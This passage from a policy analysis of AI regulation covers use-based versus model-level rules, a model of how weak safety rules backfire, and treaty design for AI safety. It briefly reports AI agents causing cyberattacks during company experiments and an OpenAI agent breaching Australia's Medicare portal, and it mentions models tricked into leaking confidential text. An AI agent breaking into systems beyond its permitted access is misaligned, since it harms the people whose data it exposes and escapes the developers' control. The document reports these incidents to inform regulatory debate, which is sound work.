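Many people would still object that a lower standard gives poorly served patients second-class protection. A wealthy hospital would have to use a fully tested tool, while a rural clinic could use one that nobody would accept in the city. The lower standard could also become permanent, because the provider would have less reason to improve its tool and the government less reason to hire doctors.

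The usual reply is that the patients' alternative may be no care at all, and that a strict standard doesn't protect people if it takes away the only help they have. This is convincing if true, but the people who say it may be trying to sell the tool or save on staff. At the Kenyan clinics, the alternative was a clinical officer without the tool, and the randomised trial found no clear difference in how often treatment failed with and without it. A regulator should ask for evidence of a benefit before accepting a lower standard because of it.

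It should also find out whether someone else could pay for the better tool. Full testing would prevent 30 more serious mistakes in the first year than the restricted tool, so if it cost another $50,000, that would be about $1,700 per mistake prevented. A government or donor might well consider that good value, and the cost per clinic would be much lower if many clinics shared the tool.

If nobody will pay, the exception could be limited by conditions like those for humanitarian devices. The clinic could use the lightly tested tool for two years, overseen by an ethics committee, as long as it had no better option. It would have to tell patients how little the tool had been tested and report mistakes, and the provider could not profit from the tool. The employer would not qualify, because it can keep paying recruiters to read the applications.

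## Can rules attached to uses replace rules for the underlying model?

The employer that screens applicants and the understaffed clinic could be renting the same model. They should be treated differently because they use it for different purposes and its mistakes harm different people. A regulator could not learn about those uses or harms by examining the model, so some lawmakers want to regulate uses rather than the model itself.

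### Why regulate the use?

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) divides AI laws into two groups. "Horizontal" laws, such as the EU AI Act, are based on the assumption that AI systems cause harm in similar ways, and they impose the same set of duties on every high-risk system. "Context-specific" rules are based on the view that most harm from AI is an old problem in a new form. Lenders refused people unfairly and doctors missed heart defects long before AI, so their regulators already know what these harms look like and which checks work.

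Park prefers context-specific rules because different uses go wrong in different ways. A system that allocates loans or jobs should be fair and explainable, while one that acts on its own, such as a self-driving car, mainly needs to be safe. Under the horizontal approach, both systems have to meet every requirement.

Another argument is that tests of a model reveal little about how it will behave in use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these tests with car crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes well enough to infer that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may comply after a small change in punctuation. The paper proposes that regulators sort applications into two tiers, with human oversight and audits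 of real results for the dangerous ones and warnings for the rest.

This is a good reason not to approve a model for every use just because it passed a test. It is a weaker argument against rules that don't depend on test scores, such as a duty to protect a model from theft or to report accidents.

### What Britain and Colorado do

The British government chose the context-specific approach in a 2023 white paper. It said it would "not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies", as Park quotes it, and would regulate AI's likely outcomes in particular applications. Existing regulators were to apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. The financial regulator would thus oversee a bank's AI loan assessor, and the medical device regulator would oversee a clinic's diagnosis software.

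Neither regulator is responsible for the model that the bank and the clinic share. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, which would have added rules for the models themselves to the sector-led approach. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

Colorado has moved from one approach towards the other. Its 2024 AI law regulated "high-risk" systems but never took effect. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump attacked it as excessive state regulation, and the Justice Department later backed an AI developer's lawsuit against it, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless the lawsuit, brought by Elon Musk's company xAI, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower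 Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new law applies when a computer system processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone's education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the deployer's main duties are to give notice that it uses the technology and, if the decision goes against someone, to describe in plain language what part the technology played and let the person have wrong data corrected. A bank will have to show customers all the data its AI used to refuse them a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

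Colorado does not exempt small organisations. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. They also apply only if the technology substantially replaces human judgement. A small lender whose staff review every recommendation could therefore have duties in Colorado and none in California.

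Colorado's law clearly covers the bank but not the retailer's help desk. The clinic is less clear. Health care is on the law's list, but the law is about decisions on who gets access to care and on what terms, so it probably doesn't apply to a tool that misses a heart defect. That danger falls to the regulators of medical devices and doctors.

The notices help where liability alone can't, because a wrongly refused applicant will at least learn that AI was involved. But they don't set a safety level, so a bank whose model wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten could meet these duties just as fully as a bank whose model wrongly refuses one in a hundred.

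Companies still don't know exactly what they will have to do. The attorney general published revised draft rules on October 6. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), submitted on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least a year between the final rules and when the first duties take effect. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and that nobody has estimated the cost of compliance.

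### Keeping AI out of some sectors for a time

Limits by sector can be much stricter than notices. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which every sector can adopt a new technology that is more productive but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology first and the others should follow as confidence grows.

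Suppose retail and social media would each gain $10 billion a year from AI. If AI caused a disaster and the sector couldn't stop using it, society would lose $500 billion in retail and $5,000 billion in social media. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that AI has such harmful uses and, if it does, a 10% chance each year that the disaster happens, so the risk starts at 1% a year. If a sector can't stop using AI in half of these cases, the expected loss in the first year is $2.5 billion in retail and $25 billion in social media.

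Retail should start using the technology at once. Social media should wait until the risk has fallen to 0.4% a year, which takes about ten years without a disaster. But the platforms would keep most of the $10 billion and bear little of the damage, so they would start immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct the timing. If such taxes aren't feasible, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough can still help.

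In their model, a more beneficial technology can, surprisingly, also warrant tighter limits. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, because the damage it could do also grows faster and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the gains over the following decades.

Much depends on how society learns about the danger. In the model, society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If the harm from AI on social media shows up only on social media, a ban there would delay the evidence needed to lift it, so a limited trial would be better. Using a different model, Gans finds that in many scenarios, making companies pay after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance.

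### How a weak rule for users can backfire

Rules for uses can also change what the maker of the model does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026) studies the maker of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model, for example into a loan assessor.

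In the paper's simplest example, the maker first raises the model's safety from zero to a level it chooses, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The specialist then adds more safety, at a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds, so each further step costs more than the one before. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals the product's final safety level. Suppose the two companies share the revenue equally.

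Without any rule, the specialist adds 0.25 of safety, however much the maker has added. It stops there because any further increase would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The maker stops at 0.25 for the same reason, so final safety is 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

A law requiring the specialist's product to reach 0.49 would make the product less safe, even though it already exceeds that level. The maker would know that the specialist has to reach 0.49 even if it starts from zero. If the maker does nothing, the specialist spends 0.2401 and receives 0.245, so it keeps 0.0049 and stays in business. The maker receives 0.245 and spends nothing, which it prefers, so safety falls to 0.49.

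A 0.01 fall in safety hardly matters, but a lower minimum can cause a larger one. With a minimum of 0.38, the maker earns 0.19 by doing nothing, still slightly more than before, and safety falls by almost a quarter. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Below that range, the maker earns more by acting as it would without a rule.

| Minimum safety required | Maker's part | Final safety | Maker earns | Specialist earns |
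|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 from specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 from specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from maker | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 from maker, 1 from specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Rules for both companies double safety and leave both better off than with no rule. Without the law, the companies couldn't rely on each other's promises to reach this result. Once the maker had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The maker would foresee this and invest less.

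A strict rule for the specialist alone also brings safety to 1. The maker then has to contribute 0.29, because with any less the specialist would lose money and give up. So the headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is too broad. The example is an argument against weak rules that bind only the specialist. Under a strict rule that binds only the specialist, the drawback is instead that the maker takes all the profit.

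A weak safety rule for one use can do more harm to the uses it leaves out than to the one it covers. Suppose the maker supplies a lender and a shop on the same terms. Without rules, it invests 0.5 in safety because its work earns revenue from two products, and both products reach a safety level of 0.75. If the law requires 0.74 in lending and nothing in retail, the maker does best by cutting its investment to 0.25. The lender makes up the difference to reach 0.74, but the shop has no reason to, so its product falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

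### What would undo the result?

Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. But its result extends beyond the single example. Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs rise in a similar way and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. Rules can still backfire when the companies bargain over the revenue. In simulations of 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares, some rules backfired under each of three ways of bargaining.

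The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a rule couldn't make the product less safe. The bank's loan assessor may be close to this case, because the applicants it wrongly refuses don't buy it. The risk of a rule backfiring is greater for products whose buyers already care about safety, which are the products that need regulation least. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, so we can't use it to tell whether a safety level of 1 is too high or too low.

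In the example with a minimum of 0.49, the maker gains only 0.0575 by leaving all the safety work to the specialist. Several things could cost it more than that:

- **Competition.** A rival that still invested 0.25 would let the specialist earn 0.1875 instead of 0.0049, so the specialist would switch if it could. Several companies sell capable models, which makes this a serious objection. Laufer and colleagues leave the effect of competition open.
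- **Buyers who can check the model.** The specialist in the example has already agreed to share revenue equally. If it could measure the model's safety and pay less for a worse one, the maker would have a reason to keep investing. But Laufer notes that a company making medical software can't easily find weaknesses it inherits from the underlying model.
- **Liability.** The maker would be more careful if it had to pay for damage caused by flaws in its model. The victims would have to be able to trace the damage to the model, and lawsuits against the specialist alone wouldn't take away the maker's saving.

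Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can make up for anything the maker leaves out. If it can't, a rule for the specialist may lead it to produce documents without improving safety, or may drive it out of the market.

Colorado's notices don't fit the example well because they don't require a lender to reach a particular safety level, so a maker can't count on lenders to fill a gap. The AI Act's high-risk duties fit better. The EU also has rules for the makers of general-purpose models, but the extra duties for the largest models concern large-scale harm. A maker could meet them and still neglect how well its model reads loan applications.

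### Choosing the words

Before a use-based rule can apply, someone has to establish what the system is used for. Under the AI Act, this depends largely on the intended purpose, which the provider writes. Suppose a company's software summarises CVs and adds a score out of ten. If the company calls the software a recruitment tool, it has to meet the high-risk requirements. By the official estimate, a new quality management system alone could cost €193,000 or more. The company would avoid these costs by calling the software a summary tool.

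Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a product's advertisements count as well as its label, but this helps less if the provider rules out recruitment in both and doesn't ask what its customers do. If 200 of its 1,000 customers use the software to rank applicants anyway, the provider has no high-risk duties towards them, even though it earns money from their use.

Colorado lawmakers avoided much of this problem by asking how the output is used in an actual decision. But a deployer can then play down the output's influence. A bank might claim that its loan officers decide for themselves, even though they accept 98 of every 100 recommendations. The draft rules contain a presumption about when a system has material influence, and Crenshaw wants the attorney general to narrow that presumption. In California, a human reviewer counts only if the person understands the output, analyses it along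 with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An inspector would need records of how often reviewers disagree with the system to check whether they meet these conditions.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with customers who go beyond the intended purpose. A deployer takes on the duties of a provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
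- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third situation closes part of the loophole. If an employer uses an ordinary office assistant to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. (A bank that builds its own loan assessor on a rented model is a provider from the start, so it doesn't need Article 25 to become one.)

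The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out its product being turned into a high-risk system. Most makers have good reason to rule this out. The employer would then have all the duties of a provider without the documents it needs to fulfil them, much like the specialist whose supplier has stopped investing in safety. The Act's general-purpose rules partly fill this gap by requiring makers to document their models' abilities and limits for companies that build systems on them.

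Article 25 can also multiply the fixed cost. If 50 employers each turned the same assistant into a recruitment tool, each would need its own quality system, while a specialist that sold one tool to all of them would need only one. Buying a finished tool would therefore usually be cheaper. This is probably good, because the specialist is more likely to know how to test the tool.

The harder problem is that many employers won't realise they have become providers. A manager who pastes 30 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five hasn't bought or built anything new. An authority would struggle to detect this use, and the employer would have little reason to report it.

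### Harm before anyone has chosen a use

Some dangers arise before a model has a deployer. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models. A rule about lending, recruitment or diagnosis could not have applied, because nobody was using the models for those purposes.

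MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. Such rules would have to bind the developer regardless of what it later sells or to whom. California's frontier law is a small step in this direction, since it requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Other flaws affect every user of a model. Suppose outsiders can trick a model into revealing confidential text. A use-based rule could require the bank and the clinic to take precautions, but the help desk, which holds its customers' addresses, might take none. Requiring the maker to fix the flaw would protect all three.

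## What changes when the parties are states?

A government can impose a safety baseline on an unwilling company, but no regulator can impose one on a state. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and most treaties let them leave, so each state has to be better off in the treaty than out of it.

States need to agree mainly about harm that crosses borders, such as cyberattacks, engineered diseases or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. One state's precautions against these harms also protect people in other states, so every state is tempted to leave the precautions to the others. Many uses of AI don't need a treaty. If a tool in a Nairobi clinic misses a heart defect, the harm falls on a patient in Kenya, and a stricter rule in France wouldn't make that patient any safer. The Kenyan government can set whatever standard suits its clinics.

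### A two-state example

Suppose states A and C each value a unit of safety at 2, whichever state it is in. State A loses *s*² by adopting a safety level of *s*. State C loses twice as much, 2*s*², because it gives up more of what it would have gained from AI.

Without an agreement, A raises its safety to *s* = 1, where a little more would cost A as much as it gains. C stops at 0.5. Their combined 1.5 units of safety are worth 3 to each. Subtracting each party's own safety costs leaves A with 2 and C with 2.5.

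Both states choose too little safety because neither counts the benefit to the other. If they have to share one level, 4/3 is best and raises their total payoff from 4.5 to 5.33. But C's payoff would fall from 2.5 to 1.78, so it refuses. A laxer common level wouldn't help, because C's payoff under any common level *s* is 4*s* − 2*s*², which is never more than 2.

| Arrangement | A's level | C's level | A's payoff | C's payoff | Total |
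|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Best common level | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3.56 | 1.78 | 5.33 |
| Best common level, A pays C 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.56 | 2.78 | 5.33 |
| Best separate levels | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Separate levels that need no payment | 1.5 | 1 | 2.75 | 3 | 5.75 |

A can bring C in by paying it more than 0.72, and can afford up to 1.56. Separate levels of 2 and 1 produce a higher total but leave A with the 2 it had anyway, so C would have to give A a small share of its gain. If neither government can get a payment through its parliament, levels of 1.5 and 1 make both states better off without a payment.

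When a national lawmaker set the rules, a single standard was often only slightly worse than tailored ones. Between states, insisting on a single standard can prevent any agreement. But states, like firms, have good reason to exaggerate their costs if that gets them a payment or a lower standard.

A state may also sign and then cheat. If C keeps its level at 1, A can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by quietly lowering its own level from 2 back to 1.

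### Why so few states might join

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that such an agreement can attract many states only when cooperation achieves little more than states would achieve by acting separately.

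Suppose there are ten states like A. Acting alone, each chooses a safety level of 1 and gets a payoff of 19. If all ten took the others' benefit into account, each would choose 10 and get 100. But a state that left the group would get 163, because it would still enjoy most of the safety while contributing little to it. Only a group of three is stable. Its members choose a level of 3 and get 23 each, while the seven outsiders get 31 each. A fourth state would get only 28 by joining, so it stays out and keeps its 31.

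The number three depends on the shape of the costs, but states are tempted to stay out whatever that shape is. In later work, Barrett looked for ways to remove this temptation. One is for members to stop trading with outsiders in the goods the treaty covers. When most countries are members, an outsider loses most of its trading partners and soon joins, but when few are, the ban may hurt members more than outsiders, who can still trade with one another. A treaty can avoid this problem by taking effect only once enough states have ratified it.

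### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used all of these methods. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, especially CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans.

Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to meet the limits. That wasn't enough for China and India, which expected to need millions of cheap refrigerators. In 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out several billion dollars.

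Members also stopped trading CFCs with outsiders and later stopped importing products that contained them. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Anyone with the right instruments can detect violations of the treaty by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers noticed unexpected emissions of one CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

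Nobody can say how much each method contributed. The problem was also easier than most, because chemical companies developed substitutes and the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. A state that gives up a dangerous AI capability may have no equally useful substitute.

### Different duties in climate agreements

Climate negotiators also gave poorer countries lighter duties, with worse results.

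| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of developing countries | Same limits, later | No binding limits | Each sets its own target |
| Help with their costs | Fund for the extra cost | Mainly projects that earned carbon credits | Climate finance |
| Trade limits on outsiders | Yes | No | No |
| Participation | Universal | Without the United States | Nearly universal, but the United States has left twice |

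Months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would exempt developing countries from new limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, then withdrew without penalty when it was going to miss its target. Many of the countries that still had targets cut their emissions, partly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed, but global carbon dioxide emissions rose by around 40% between 1997 and 2012.

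Almost every state joined the Paris Agreement, which lets each one choose its own target. The goal is to keep warming well below 2°C, but in 2025 the UN's environment programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C even if every state kept its promises. Barrett's model predicts something like this, because a treaty that requires little more than states would do anyway can attract nearly all of them.

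The difference between Montreal and Kyoto suggests that lighter duties work better if they are temporary and come with funding and a penalty for staying out. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a wider study of treaties that also supports enforcement. In that study, Hoffman and colleagues found that most treaties fail to achieve their aims, and that those with enforcement linked to trade or finance do best. This is a correlation, and it may arise because states accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already want to keep.

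### Do poorer countries lose more from AI safety?

LaForge (2024) writes in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", or missing out on what AI could do for their farms, hospitals and schools. LaForge warns that licensing schemes that might suit the EU or China could stifle start-ups in Kenya or Brazil. Developing countries also have little say in the rules. Of nearly 500 AI policies and standards from 2011 to 2023, two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7% from Latin America and Africa.

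If this is right, poorer countries are in C's position. But LaForge offers no survey of governments, and what a country gives up depends on the rule. Kenya, for example, loses a lot if a rule keeps diagnostic tools out of its clinics but little if the rule makes developers protect their largest models from theft.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety helps countries adopt technology. Kenyans took up the mobile payment service M-PESA partly because they trusted its security. Neglecting security can also be expensive. A 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP.

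If this argument is right, C's cost would be lower in the two-state example. If safety cost C less than about 1.4 times what it costs A, instead of twice as much, C would accept the best common level without payment. But the evidence is limited. M-PESA also succeeded because few Kenyans had bank accounts, and the Costa Rican attack is a reason to spend more on computer security, which a country can do without joining a treaty on AI models. The argument is strongest for measures that protect the country that pays for them, and a government has reason to adopt those anyway.

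Poorer countries also differ greatly from one another. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, contrast India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, which can shape rules, with small island states that depend on templates from international organisations. They recommend phasing in duties for countries with little capacity and creating an international source of funding, much as the Montreal Protocol did. In their view, a country gains little from taking part in negotiations if it can't evaluate a model or access computing power.

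The state with the most to lose may be a rich one. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025) recounts that US Vice President J.D. Vance warned at the 2025 AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The United States hosts many of the leading developers, so it might lose more than any other country from strict limits on the most capable models. It could then be C in the example, and poorer countries would have to pay it to join or let it meet a lower standard. They would probably dislike both options.

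### Paying with access to AI

States can be offered benefits other than money in return for accepting a safety standard. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that leading states or companies could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and part of the profits. It suggests making these benefits conditional on joining safety agreements, as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered help with civilian nuclear technology alongside efforts to limit its dangers.

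Continuing access is easier to withdraw than a single payment. If A pays C 1 on the day C signs, C can keep the money and let its safety slip. If A instead provides computing power every month, it can stop when C breaks the agreement. But A can also threaten to stop for unrelated reasons, such as a vote at the United Nations. A country that has built its hospitals' software on the promised access would then be worse off than if it had never accepted. Dennis and colleagues therefore call for ways to hold the provider to the agreement too.

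What the leading state shares also affects how hard others compete. A country that expects a share of the profits no matter who wins has less reason to rush out a dangerous system. But if the leader shares the technology itself, a country that was too far behind to compete may think it can win and start taking risks to catch up. It is safer for the leader to share profits, or access to a finished system it still controls, than to share advanced chips or the weights of a capable model, which it can't easily take back.

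### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states whose laws and enforcement meet minimum standards. Each state's own regulator would deal with its companies. Military and intelligence systems would be exempt.

Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. States already do something similar in aviation. If a country doesn't meet international safety standards, the US aviation authority can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

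The proposal also tries to solve the enforcement problem. Punishing an outsider usually harms the state that does it, so each member would rather leave it to another. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should have to write the trade limits into its own law to become certified, so that a member that stopped enforcing them would risk its certificate. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack argue that a few major players could start the regime and that the trade rules would draw in the rest.

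In the two-state example, a trade ban that cost C more than 0.72 would make it accept the common level, just as a payment would. But C would be left with 1.78, compared with at least 2.5 if nobody had proposed the treaty. A poor country that joined on these terms would have good reason to resent the treaty and enforce it half-heartedly. Trager and colleagues would soften this by having the organisation monitor companies for states that lack the staff, and by sharing safe AI technology.

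Trade limits may also be harder to apply to AI than to CFCs. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but can't tell by inspecting a car which AI model its engineers used. The members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, and in 1993 decided that this wasn't feasible. A rule covering every product with uncertified AI in its supply chain would face the same difficulty. Limits on chips are more practical, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. They would deter a state that wants to train large models, but not one that is content to download them.

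Someone would also have to define the minimum standard. Most proposals start with the amount of computation used to train a model, but the thresholds in Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Inspectors would rely on tests of models above the threshold, but Britain's AI Security Institute says such tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe. For now, an international body could more easily check that a state has a competent regulator than that its models are as safe as other states' models.

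The regime also depends on which states belong to it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left, others could follow, and that some states might use inspections to learn industrial secrets.

### When would rivals limit AI out of self-interest?

A moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work, is much stricter than a safety baseline. Critics usually say that no state would keep to a moratorium, because its rival would carry on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this objection with a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. In the model, racing carries an assumed 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both states, whichever caused it.

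A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Two equally capable states compete for a prize worth 100. If both pause to make their systems safe, each still has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. A state that races while the other pauses wins nine times out of ten. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of getting a disaster instead of the prize.

- **The disaster would cost each state less than about 196.** Both states race. Even if the other paused, racing would pay.
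- **It would cost between about 196 and 2,170.** Each state prefers to pause if the other does, but to race if the other races.
- **It would cost more than about 2,170.** Each state pauses whatever the other does.

A mutual pause is therefore stable even if a disaster is only about twice as bad as winning is good. For a state to pause alone, a disaster would have to be far worse than that, because pausing while the other state races reduces the risk of disaster only from 15% to 13.5%.

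Roussel and colleagues find that when one state is ahead, it may pause because it is likely to win anyway and fears a disaster, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. They also find that a pause is easier to sustain when the state that comes second loses less. Credible benefit sharing could therefore help with rivals as well as with poorer countries.

The result counters the claim that a moratorium can never be in a state's interest. It doesn't establish that one is in any state's interest today, since that depends on how bad governments think a disaster would be. As evidence that concern is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Governments may judge the danger differently. Two of the seven researchers belong to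 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

In the middle range, each state needs to know what the other is doing, so inspections would be most valuable there. States may also want the right to leave an agreement, which makes them more willing to join but means their rivals have to plan for their departure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far.

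### A breach in another country

In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

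Australians bore the harm, but the company's precautions were decided in the United States. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and prevents $8 million of harm to Americans and $5 million to people elsewhere. It is worth taking, but a US lawmaker who counted only the harm to Americans wouldn't require it.

Australia could respond by making safety a condition of doing business there. But its market is small, and shutting OpenAI out might hurt Australian users more than the company. The threat would be more credible if many countries made it together.

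States would find it much easier to agree on prompt notice than on a common level of safety. The burden on a company of telling a foreign government about a breach is about the same whatever that country gains from AI, so a uniform rule doesn't put a state like C at a disadvantage. Prompt notice would have given Australian officials three more months to check what the agent had seen and close the gap, though it wouldn't have prevented the breach.

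### What states had agreed by late 2026

States had made several promises by the end of November, but none of the main agreements set a safety baseline that an outside body could enforce.

In July, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported a founding agreement for a new international body. The same month, a Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), described the two leading AI powers as moving further apart. In September, however, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The channel resembles a military crisis hotline more than a common standard, but each side can benefit from it without much trust in the other.

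On November 9, the leaders of nine states signed a declaration in Paris, along with nine companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither the United States nor China signed.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and agreed to publish results in a standard format. The developers committed to having ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when it crosses borders. The signatories supported promptly sharing information about incidents like the Australian one, but agreed only to explore whether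 a new mechanism for cooperating on them would help. The declaration has no fund, trade limits or penalties.

Two weeks later, a summit in Barbados took up the concerns of poorer countries. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These pools could do for AI what the Montreal fund did for refrigerators if somebody pays for them and makes access depend on meeting safety standards. The summit's final statement only urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more.

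At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation means "agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI systems", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

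A year would be fast. Governments took two and a half years to go from their first general treaty on the ozone layer to the limits in the Montreal Protocol, and almost three more to agree on the fund that led China and India to join.
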